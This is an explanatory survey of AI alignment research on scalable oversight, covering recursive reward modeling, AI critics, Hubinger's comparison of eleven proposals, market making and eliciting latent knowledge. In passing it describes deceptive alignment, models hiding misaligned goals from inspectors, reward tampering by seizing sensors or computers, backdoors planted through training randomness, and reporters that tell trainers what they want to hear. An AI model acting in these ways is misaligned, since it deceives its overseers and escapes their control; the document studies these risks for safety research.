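One example in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is a model that writes fantasy novels. Suppose that reading a novel takes ten hours and that training the model takes 5,000 comparisons, each between two new novels. The judges would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

Developers would therefore train the assistants first. One summarizes the plot, another tracks how the characters develop, a third checks spelling and grammar, and a fourth assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few can write a good novel. People could train the plot summarizer by comparing summaries of short stories, with each comparison taking minutes. If a judge with the assistants' reports can compare two novels in half an hour, the 5,000 comparisons take 2,500 hours. The reward model learns from those comparisons, and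 the novelist model trains on its scores.

The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks that the magic works the same way in chapter 30 as in chapter 3, training doesn't reward the novelist model for keeping it consistent, and may favor something the assistants do check at the expense of consistency. Leike and colleagues suggested having one model propose what to check and another point out what the list leaves out.

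"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) compared recursive reward modeling to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, and the user gives feedback at every level. Such a company can do work that no single person could do or even evaluate. But the paper left open whether small mistakes by one assistant would lead to larger ones in the next model. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, each aligned model would help produce another, and the case for safety would work like a proof by induction.

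### Judging plans or judging results

Leike and colleagues described RRM as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. The new model does the task however it can, and a person with some assistants judges the result, rather than working out an answer for the model to copy. In a reply collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Leike explained that people split up only the evaluation, not the task. For example, one model proposes a plan and another identifies its biggest weakness. The person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly.

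Judging results could make RRM more competitive. Like the approval version of amplification, RRM needs only people's feedback and can use ideas that no person would have had. Hubinger pointed out that it can also teach a system long-term strategies, which the system would have no incentive to learn if it were trained to win approval for each step. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favor. A panel that had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it, but could have told that it worked after seeing how the game went.

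Waiting until a novel is finished to judge it carries little risk, because an unread manuscript does no harm. The risk is much greater with a system that acts in the world, because its actions have already had their effects by the time people see the results.

In 2021, Christiano described this freedom as both RRM's advantage over amplification and the source of its danger. A model can act on intuitions that people couldn't understand, in ways that nobody could have recognized as good beforehand. But a group of weaker models then has to keep a stronger one in check, and failure could be catastrophic. He also expected developers to screen plans in advance, which would leave only plans that look harmless until someone carries them out.

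In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) considered a model that designs a new drug and is very good at predicting biological processes but can't explain them. Even with an equally capable assistant, people can't tell whether the drug is safe without testing it on patients, and a trial won't reveal a side effect that takes many years to appear. Leike acknowledged that recursive reward modeling wouldn't work well here unless developers had enough safety margin to learn from real-world results.

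Christiano returned to the trade-off in 2023. He argued that if people judge proposed actions, a system easily becomes less competitive, because it will learn things about the consequences that its overseers don't know. If they judge outcomes, the surest way for the system to earn a high reward may be to take control of the sensors, the reward signal or the computers it runs on. People could lose control suddenly, because the system would gain nothing by trying this before it was capable enough to succeed.

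Leike and colleagues had already discussed this danger under the name "reward tampering". In the video game Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary code while playing, so a system trained to play it could in theory give itself a higher score. They found such examples somewhat contrived and thought that good software design might prevent the problem. Hubinger added a danger specific to RRM. If the models at different levels each have goals for the final result, they could compete for control of the process, which would make it less capable as well as less safe.

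Judging plans in advance also has a safety drawback. According to Christiano, if it makes a system much less competitive, the model probably understands things its overseers don't, which could make deception more likely. He didn't think either problem was serious for the models of the time, but he expected both to grow. He also saw the two kinds of judging as ends of a single scale, so developers could mix them and adjust the balance as they learned what was risky. Ought's process supervision is near the cautious end of that scale.

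### Is checking easier than producing?

The safety of imitative amplification depends on whether HCH, the idealized tree of people, would be wise and trustworthy. Christiano thought the safety of RRM depended on whether a strong model could outwit a team of weaker ones. Leike described a more even contest, in which a capable model tries to slip malicious code past a motivated person who has an equally capable assistant. The person and assistant have the advantage if checking work is easier than producing it.

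Leike offered evidence for this from many fields, including peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That is encouraging, but two committees can agree and both be wrong, and most authors aren't trying to hide flaws from them.

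Leike acknowledged that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers may not be able to judge by results either, because they can't safely run a program that might break out of its test environment. Leike thought rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw, in which case the judges would lose their advantage.

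### Summarizing whole books

By 2021, Leike had moved to OpenAI, where he and Christiano managed a team that tested several layers of supervision on a single task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model summarized each passage, then combined those summaries in groups of 10 to 13 into summaries of longer sections, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. This usually took four levels. At each level, the model's input also included as many of its summaries of earlier parts of the story as would fit.

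People supervised one step at a time. They wrote example summaries for the model to copy, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. They didn't need to read the book, because they could learn what had happened from the model's lower-level summaries. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, together over 50 times as long as supervising a single step. In the time needed for 100,000 of these examples and comparisons, people could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

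For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote summaries and rated the other summaries of the same book from 1 to 7. The larger version of the model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the smaller had 6 billion. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries scored no higher than these, but the human average was well above the model's.

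The experiment also gave some evidence for training models on human judgments rather than on imitation alone. At summarizing single passages, a small model trained on 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 comparisons between summaries did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 human-written summaries. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as written summaries.

Summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

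Judges at higher levels could not catch this, because they compared each summary only with the text the model had received. Above the first level, that text consisted of other summaries, so an accurate summary of a mistaken one counted as good. Wu and colleagues would have liked judges to consult the book where necessary, but their models could take in only limited text, and consulting it would have made judging harder. Even that might not have helped with a slow buildup of resentment, where each sign is too minor to mention in a summary. Ought's judges had faced the same difficulty with movie reviews.

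Wu and colleagues showed that people could supervise a long task without doing it themselves, but training on the upper levels added little. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The last large model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the decline and didn't rule out a bug.

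### Help with finding flaws

An assistant can also point out mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticize short summaries of stories and articles. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game, since the king is a character from Minecraft.

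Paid labelers tried to find as many flaws as they could in each summary. Some worked alone, and others could adopt, edit or ignore up to eight critiques written by the model. Labelers who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious.

The labelers might have been accepting bad criticism. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. These writers, who knew about the flaw, then reviewed the critiques to judge whether each labeler had found it.

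| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The labelers found more real flaws with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the model's critiques were much less helpful than those written by people. Leike wrote that the result made him much more optimistic about RRM. To explain why the critiques helped, he suggested that the labelers might not have been very careful, or that a model doesn't need to be very smart to notice random flaws. If the labelers were careless, the benefit might be smaller for experts who check thoroughly. The task was also easy, taking people up to about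 ten minutes, so the experiment couldn't show whether critiques help people evaluate work they can't judge alone.

The experiment tested only the judging half of RRM. Saunders and colleagues didn't train the summarizer on the assisted judgments, though they named this as a possible next step.

### When a model knows more than it tells

An assistant is useful only if it reports the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared the same model's abilities to write an answer, tell whether an answer is flawed (discriminating), and explain the flaw (critiquing).

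The researchers had the model write two answers to a question. To measure discrimination, they kept the answer that the model scored as less likely to be flawed. To measure critiquing, they had the model criticize both answers, asked a person how serious each criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious criticism. They then compared the quality of the answers each method kept with that of an ordinary answer from the model.

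If the model's own score picks the better answer 80% of the time and its critiques do so 70% of the time, the difference of ten percentage points suggests that the model can detect some flaws it doesn't explain. Researchers call this difference the discriminator-critique gap. In the actual experiment, discrimination beat critiquing on the summaries and on a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and on reading comprehension questions.

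The gap on the summaries stayed about the same size as the models got larger. This was worrying because RRM depends on assistants improving along with the models they help to judge. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also became better at detecting flaws, so their critiques still left out relevant knowledge. If the pattern continues, larger models won't solve the problem, and developers will have to find a way to train models to report more of their knowledge.

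The gap could also have more innocent explanations. For example, the model might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this person often makes mistakes, without detecting any particular mistake in the answer. The measurement could also understate the gap, because a person checked the critiques. The model could suggest possible flaws and leave the person to reject the false ones, but it had no such help when discriminating.

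Leike considered the gap surprisingly small. OpenAI's researchers had since struggled to reproduce it clearly on toy problems or on a set of programming tasks designed for the purpose. He took this as a sign that the models of the time were fairly good at explaining what was wrong with their answers, but he still found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink as models got larger.

Even an honest model may be unable to justify a correct answer. Leike gave the example of a program that works only if a certain number is prime. The model has a reliable intuition that the number is prime, but no evidence. The assistant can point out the lack of evidence, and the judge can reject the program. Rejecting it protects people if the model is lying, but if the intuition is right, they may have to use a much slower program, which makes RRM less competitive.

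### A critic for computer code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI described a much stronger critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find mistakes in computer code written by ChatGPT. Saunders and colleagues had trained their models to copy human critiques, but CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its own critiques.

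Rating a critique is hard without knowing what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention.

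CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Two years earlier, human critiques had been clearly better. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely still outperform the model, and noted that the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular programming library. People had also devised the inserted bugs and could explain them, which made them easier to judge than flaws no person would recognize.

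The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. Most of these errors were in tasks that didn't involve code, even though CriticGPT had been trained to review code. Raters working without help had therefore been approving faulty training data for a widely used system, which is the problem RRM was meant to solve.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more invented ones. A judge who believes a false report may reject a good answer and train the next model on the mistake. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the model's own and reported fewer invented ones.

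## The 2020 comparison of eleven proposals

Until 2020, most papers and forum threads on these methods dealt with one at a time, so readers had to piece together any comparison themselves. In "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI", dated May 29, 2020, Hubinger compared the main ones on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. It is the fullest record of how the options looked shortly before opinion shifted. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments that December, and OpenAI's work on book summaries and critiques came after that.

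Hubinger compared his own versions of the proposals, and he warned that the people who proposed the original methods might not endorse his versions. In his version of debate, the debaters can inspect each other's internal workings, which they couldn't do in the 2018 game. His version of RRM has an overseer check how the model reasons, a step that Leike and colleagues had left optional. He considered only ways of building advanced AI with machine learning, and left out alternatives such as a worldwide agreement not to build it.

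Seven of the eleven entries are forms of amplification, debate or RRM, each with an added safeguard. The other four take quite different routes.

### Which ones might keep up

Two of the seven combine amplification with reinforcement learning. In "amplification with an auxiliary RL objective", H attempts some task, such as a game of debate, with M's help, and developers reward M both for imitating the amplified answers and for H's success. In "amplification alongside RL", developers train a separate agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, while M learns to give H the information H needs to predict the agent's actions. Developers then discard the agent and use only M.

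| Proposal | Could developers afford to train it? | Could the result do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Probably for thinking tasks, but not for fine motor control. Training could also stall if models are too opaque to pass the safety check. | Yes, if trained people can always split up problems they can't solve |
| Approval-based amplification | Perhaps more easily, since approval may teach more per example than imitation. Models that hide how they win approval would be harder to check. | Better than HCH if people recognize good ideas they wouldn't have had, worse if bad ideas fool them |
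| RRM | It needs only feedback and can learn from delayed results, but has to work for a general model and not just one task. | It can use new ideas and long-term strategies, unless the models compete for control |
| Debate | Similar self-play worked in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, but human judges limit the amount of data. | Strongest in theory, perhaps with little advantage in practice |
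| Amplification with an auxiliary RL objective | The reward adds information that imitation lacks, but developers have to run the task. | The same as HCH if training ends on imitation alone, otherwise uncertain |
| Amplification alongside RL | The agent trains with few restrictions, but developers have to train two models. | The same as HCH if HCH can predict the agent |

Nearly every verdict is conditional. Hubinger ran no experiments, didn't rank the proposals and rejected none of them outright, so the table is more useful for identifying what researchers still had to find out than for judging which method was ahead.

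Three of the six rows depend on what HCH, the idealized tree of people, can do. The combinations with reinforcement learning were meant to overcome the weak training signal of pure imitation. Developers could train M with rewards at first, then phase the rewards out so that M ended up imitating HCH. This helps only if success at the task is closely related to what a tree of people would do. If M had found a strategy that no such tree would produce, the final stage would presumably train it away. The combinations might make training more efficient, but in this form they can't solve a problem that people are unable to split up. Developers could instead keep the rewards and limit how far M strays from HCH, but then the system's safety depends on how they measure that distance and whether a small departure from HCH is harmless.

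A reader doubted that approval teaches a model more than imitation, because a score contains much less information than a complete answer. The reply was that models trained by reinforcement learning often learn more than models trained to copy behavior. Hubinger had already acknowledged that the advantage might disappear if a powerful language model measured how close M's answers were to the ones M was copying.

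He thought the theory gave a strong reason to expect debate to perform well, since debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, while he credited approval-based amplification and RRM with reaching only NP. But no real model is a perfect debater, so he thought the practical difference might be very small. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that realistic debaters reach only MA, which supports this caution.

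### Why each method needed a second safeguard

Amplification, debate and RRM specify what developers train a model to do (outer alignment), but the model may end up with a different goal (a failure of inner alignment). Hubinger was most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that developers won't change its goal before they deploy it. Judging its answers more carefully wouldn't expose such a model, because the answers would be good. He considered amplification and debate promising for outer alignment, but didn't think anyone had a strong candidate for inner alignment. Nine of the eleven proposals therefore include a second technique in their names, and the other two also rely on transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model.

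For imitative amplification, Hubinger compared two safeguards. With intermittent oversight, H and the assistants inspect the model each time developers update the version that H consults. Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of training and penalizes the model in proportion to how likely H and the assistants think it is to do something catastrophic. Occasional inspections may come too late, since a model that is already deceptive can try to hide its deception. Constant inspection might prevent deception from developing, but it might also teach the model to look safe to that inspector. Five of the eleven proposals use relaxed adversarial training.

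One commenter described how intermittent oversight might fail. Suppose the newest model realizes that its goals differ from H's and decides to conceal this. H asks the previous model to help inspect it, but while helping, that model realizes the same thing about itself and also decides to conceal it. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem and that detecting it early enough could be quite difficult.

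His preferred solution was to check for a simpler property, myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what HCH would say, without considering the answer's consequences. It would therefore have no reason to behave well now as a means to some later goal. Myopia might be easier to verify than honesty, but when a reader asked what verifying it would involve, the answer was that nobody really knew yet.

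### The cost of going beyond human ideas

The more freedom a model has to find solutions that people wouldn't, the harder it is to predict what it will do. If a hospital wants to shorten its waiting times, a model trained by recursive reward modeling (RRM) might follow a year-long plan whose first steps look pointless. The hospital may get better results than it would from a model trained to imitate people, but it can rely less on the good intentions of the people involved in the process.

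That freedom can also rule out the simplest form of the myopia check. Imitation and approval apply to one answer at a time, so the overseer only has to check that the model isn't planning beyond that answer. A debater has to plan several statements ahead to win. It can be allowed to plan for the rest of the debate, but it mustn't plan for future debates, or it could lose this one on purpose to gain something later. Hubinger thought it would be much harder to tell how far ahead a model was planning than whether it was planning at all. RRM has the same difficulty if its rewards depend on long-term results.

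Hubinger pointed out that the trade-off isn't strict, because a model trained for approval or by reward modeling might also be better at helping to inspect other models. If so, some of the added capability would help keep the system safe. He didn't know which effect would be larger. Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training remained the proposal he worked on most and was probably most optimistic about.

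### Doing without agents, people or generality

The remaining entries restrict what the system does. In microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, developers train a model only to predict data. People then examine the model to see what it has learned, and make the decisions themselves. Hubinger thought this could be enough for someone running a company, who makes a small number of important decisions, but not for work that needs more decisions than people can practically make. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) later discussed a different way to use predictive models, which is to get useful work from language models by carefully choosing what to have them predict. It warned that this approach also has potentially fatal safety problems.

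STEM AI would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, so it would know little about people and be worse at tricking them. It could still be very valuable, for instance by helping to cure diseases, but it couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people. The world might then get powerful new technology without getting better at making AI safe. One commenter doubted the idea would work, because useful science may require a human perspective.

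Narrow reward modeling trains a system for a single domain and has it stop when it meets an unfamiliar situation. It is competitive only if people don't need more general systems. The last proposal, reinforcement learning with transparency tools, would reward agents for cooperating in a simulated world, in the hope of making them cooperative, as evolution did with humans. Hubinger worried that the agents might learn to cooperate with one another but not with us.

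### How readers received it

MIRI, where Hubinger worked, announced the comparison on its blog in June 2020. Readers on the AI Alignment Forum were enthusiastic, and one said it had become their standard introduction for newcomers. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, was glad it existed. Most of the proposals were already scattered across blog posts, but Shah thought the field had badly lacked an article that described even one of them in full.

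Shah disagreed with how Hubinger assessed outer alignment, which was to ask what a model would do if it achieved the best possible score on its training objective. Perfect scores can involve strange behavior that never comes up in practice. For almost any objective, the best strategy is arguably to tamper with the scoring so that it always reports zero error, which means hardly any objective would pass this test. Hubinger judged microscope AI, for example, probably not outer aligned because of an argument about perfect predictors. That argument relies on a calculation no computer could carry out, and Hubinger didn't think it ruled the proposal out.

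Another reader questioned the split between training and performance competitiveness, arguing that if more training always improves a system, then one that performs badly just hasn't had enough training, and there is only one kind of competitiveness. The reply was that most systems stop improving at some point, as AlphaZero did. The reader answered that a developer with more money can train a larger model. That is true, but more spending doesn't help if the method itself limits performance, and imitative amplification can't outperform HCH however much a developer spends.

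A third reader noticed that at least eight of the eleven proposals involved some form of recursive supervision, and worried that researchers had given up the advantages of pursuing varied approaches. Hubinger had also said that the field hadn't explored the full range of options. This criticism looks better in hindsight than it may have at the time, because similar methods can all fail for the same reason, and Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments would affect amplification as well as debate.

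### Market making

Hubinger soon proposed another approach in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It resembles debate, but uses a forecaster and an adversary instead of two debaters.

Suppose the question is whether a city should build a tram line. The forecaster predicts a 60% chance that H will say yes after hearing all the arguments. The adversary looks for the argument that will change this forecast the most, and points out that the route crosses a flood plain. The forecast drops to 25%. The adversary can now move the forecast more by arguing the other way, so it explains that the track will be raised, and the forecast climbs to 70%. They continue until no argument changes the forecast. Developers train the forecaster to predict H's final opinion and the adversary to move the forecast, then keep only the forecaster.

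The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents and a trader can raise the chance of the event to 90%, buying it earns an expected 30 cents. The price is therefore stable only when nobody can profit by changing the odds. In market making, the adversary changes the odds with arguments, so a stable forecast should match what H would think after hearing every argument that matters.

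Hubinger expected the method to be at least as competitive as debate, because it covers every persuasive argument, not just those for two positions. He considered its main attraction to be its compatibility with the simpler myopia check. The method also depends on that check, since an adversary that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing its information a little at a time.

A commenter on *AI safety via market making* argued that market making would be less competitive than debate. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the two sides can narrow a disagreement to a single addition in about ten rounds, because H only has to decide which of them is right. In market making, H has to reach the correct total, which takes 1,023 additions.

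Hubinger's answer was to let the adversary quote the forecaster's own predictions. The adversary could cite the forecaster's total for each half of the list, so H would only have to add two numbers. Those totals will be reliable if the forecaster first learns to get single numbers right, then pairs, then longer lists. He concluded that in theory this would let market making answer any question a computer can answer, which is more than debate can do even with cross-examination.

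The commenter objected that H would have to trust predictions H couldn't check. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend that prediction by citing the first claim. The method works only if each argument relies on simpler questions than the one it answers, and outside arithmetic it is often unclear which questions are simpler. Amplification can also go in circles this way, but in debate an opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough. Hubinger thought H could avoid circles in principle, but the commenter doubted that anyone could do so in practice.

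Another difficulty is that some questions take a very long time to settle. A commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still argue about. If a question needs far more discussion than any in training, the forecaster might report what H would think after a few rounds rather than what H would eventually conclude. Hubinger said the outcome would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knew. He guessed that the forecaster would become deceptive if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time.

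He had called for experiments, but few people took up the idea. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes showed that existing language models could play the roles, but had not yet implemented the training the proposal depends on. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page is a stub that lists three posts. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposed market making as an alternative to debate for groups of language models.

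## Christiano's move from amplification to eliciting what models know

Christiano began to doubt amplification well before he published his reasons. In a 2021 exchange about his research, he recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed new ingredients and was discussing this with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly Irving. During those months he was also answering Yudkowsky's objections and offering prize money for more.

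Christiano attributed the delay to his move to applied work in 2016, which left him less time for theory, and said his later posts were largely an effort to catch up in public. If he remembered correctly, part of the change outsiders noticed in 2020 had happened two years earlier. He also said he had probably always been able to imagine some way each version of amplification could fail.

One early worry was translation, which Christiano remembered discussing at a workshop in about 2016. In this example, nobody in the tree of people speaks French, and they have to translate from it using a billion French sentences paired with English versions. Each half of the tree could study half the data and pass up a summary. But the model that learns to imitate the tree needs those summaries whenever it translates a new sentence, and they may be too large for it to memorize and take too much work to recompute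 each time. An ordinary neural network trained directly on the sentences doesn't have this problem, because it never has to justify what it has learned.

### Information that nobody can check

In June 2020, Christiano published a more general version of the problem, about what he called inaccessible information. He considered information accessible if people can get it from a model in one of two ways. The first is to check the model's answers directly, for example by waiting to hear whether Alice says what the model predicted. The second is to rely on the model's ability transferring from answers people can check to ones they can't, since the simplest model that gets the first kind right may get some of the second kind right too. For example, a model that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day might also be able to predict the next month, though Christiano wasn't sure it would.

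It is harder to find out what Alice is thinking. A model may need a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words, but nobody can check that picture, and the simplest model that predicts her words won't also describe her thoughts in plain English. Similarly, a customer can read a bank statement but can't so easily check how much money is in the account, and a user can see what is on a computer screen but not whether someone has broken into the computer.

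Developers could still train a model to answer such questions by rewarding answers that are correct where people can check them, and plausible and consistent where people can't. But a model could do well at this in two ways. If someone asks whether Alice is happy, an honest model reports what it has inferred about her. Another model replaces the question with one about which answer its trainer will like best. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. It scores at least as well as honesty, and better whenever the truth looks wrong to the trainer. It may also be easier to learn, since a model that already understands people and its own training only has to make the substitution. A weak model would be bad at predicting what its trainers want to hear, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

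People could refuse to rely on anything they can't check, but Christiano expected them to lose to competitors who did rely on it. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by running tests on easily measured quantities. Such a company would let its software become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests don't measure either. People are also at a disadvantage because they need to know whether a plan really leaves them in a good position, while a dangerous AI system can pursue almost any long-term goal that it can measure.

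Amplification can't close this gap if a model learns things the tree of people never works out, because the distilled model then never learns them either. Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be a scalable solution on their own. Six months later, he and Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which gave a further reason for that conclusion. When a commenter asked whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification, he said no. He was trying to identify its hardest cases and suspected other methods would struggle with them too.

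### Searching for a guide that people can use

A month later he had a possible answer and was more hopeful. He called it "learning the prior", and Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 under the name "imitative generalization".

Barnes's example is a collection of labeled dog photos in which every husky happens to be on snow. A second collection has no labels, and some of its huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first collection may learn that a lot of white in the lower half of a photo means "husky", and will mislabel the huskies on grass. The people available to label photos don't know the breeds, so they can't correct these mistakes directly. But they would find a rule about snow much less believable than a rule about what the dog looks like.

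Developers therefore search for a guide, written z, that people could use to label photos. They choose the z that maximizes

log Prior(z) + the sum, over all labeled photos, of log P(label | photo, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the guide before they see any data. The second measures how well they would predict the known labels if they assumed the guide was true. Here are three possible guides with made-up numbers for 100 photos of huskies:

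| Guide | How plausible people find it | Probability they give to each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like | 1% | 95% | −9.7 |
| Huskies are the dogs in photos with a white lower half | 0.0001% | 95% | −18.9 |
| Huskies are a kind of dog | 90% | 50% | −69.4 |

The second guide fits the photos as well as the first, but people find it hard to believe. The third is the most believable but helps little with labeling. The first is therefore chosen, and people use it to label a sample of the new photos. A model then learns to copy their answers.

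The search has to score far more guides than anyone could read, so neural networks still do most of the scoring. One network learns to imitate people's judgments of plausibility, and another learns to imitate the labels they would give. But each network handles only the kind of example it was trained on. Generalizing from huskies on snow to huskies on grass depends on people's idea of what a breed is, rather than on whatever pattern a network happens to learn.

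A reader pointed out that this doesn't rule out rare disasters. Suppose each answer has a one-in-100,000 chance of being catastrophic, and a model trains on 10,000 answers and then gives 100,000 more. It has a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality. Preventing rare failures would take additional techniques, but those can't help until people can tell good answers from bad ones, which the guide was meant to help them do.

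On harder tasks the guide might have to fill a library, and people would need amplification or debate to consult it, so the proposal still included amplification. In July 2020, Christiano wrote that he no longer knew of an obstacle likely to rule out amplification and debate, although a lot of work remained.

### Why the guide fell short

It is hard to write down everything a neural network can learn in a form that people can use. Barnes gave the example of a blind person who labels photos from written instructions and would have to work through each image pixel by pixel. One alternative was to make z a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dog ears. People could then use the network's abilities without putting them into words, but they would have to notice if a part labeled "husky" really detected snow.

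According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis, Christiano first imagined z as much bigger than a neural network, with another model summarizing it for people. About a year later, he thought z would have to mirror the structure of the network that a developer would have trained without any safeguards. Irving reached a similar view in April 2022. If they are right, imitative generalization becomes much like studying a trained model directly, as in microscope AI. The analysis also quotes a 2021 interview in which Barnes said that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

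Christiano found a case in which the method could fail even if people could read the guide. Suppose the best way to predict a video is to simulate atoms and then work out what the camera would record. A guide that describes how to do this is enough to predict every pixel. Adding a chapter on which atoms make up a dog or a burglar wouldn't improve the predictions, and it would make the guide less plausible overall by adding claims that could be wrong. The search would therefore leave that chapter out, and people couldn't use the guide to find out whether the video shows a burglar.

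He noticed that this story can't be literally true, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer itself. But the same problem could arise with any guide written in sufficiently unfamiliar terms, so he went back to looking for a better method.

### What he thought of amplification in 2021

When a reader asked in 2021 whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification, Christiano replied that it was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though still not fully worked out. The limits on what the resulting models could do included inaccessible information and the size of the tree. He still thought the tree could be arbitrarily large compared with what a person can follow, but it now seemed that the model's own ability limited how large the tree could be.

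In the example with ten subquestions per question, the seventh model can stand in for a tree of more than a million people only if it can produce, in a single pass, the answers the whole tree would reach. If developers can't train a model that outperforms a tree of 1,111 people, more rounds of amplification won't help.

Christiano saw imitative generalization as a continuation of amplification, with HCH as the ceiling for both in basically the same way. He regarded them as training strategies rather than "paradigms", each meant to handle cases where earlier strategies had failed.

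He had described this way of working in March 2021. He would propose a training method, then look for any plausible story in which it produced a system that deceived people and resisted correction, or in which it couldn't compete with unrestricted training. If he found one, he changed the method or looked for a new one. Thinking of one way a method could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and the stories can involve AI systems that don't exist yet. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%.

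This standard is demanding because Christiano considered a failure story plausible until someone showed that it wasn't. When he said that amplification wasn't enough, he meant that he could describe a situation in which it would fail, not that he predicted it would fail in practice. He thought Irving had never been as worried about these problems, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and that only experiments would matter.

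### The diamond in the vault

By December 2021, when AXRP interviewed him, Christiano was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. That month, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which set out the problem that imitative generalization had failed to solve.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for plans that lead to such videos. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake that looks just as good on video. But to predict the second video correctly, the predictor has to take the swap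 into account. ELK is the problem of getting the system to report facts like this, which it uses in its predictions but people can't see in the video.

An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would use scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that the reporter stays honest in harder ones. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

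- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge the scene correctly. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. For example, if the thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The human simulator is a version of the instrumental policy from 2020, but the vault example makes the failure easier to picture.

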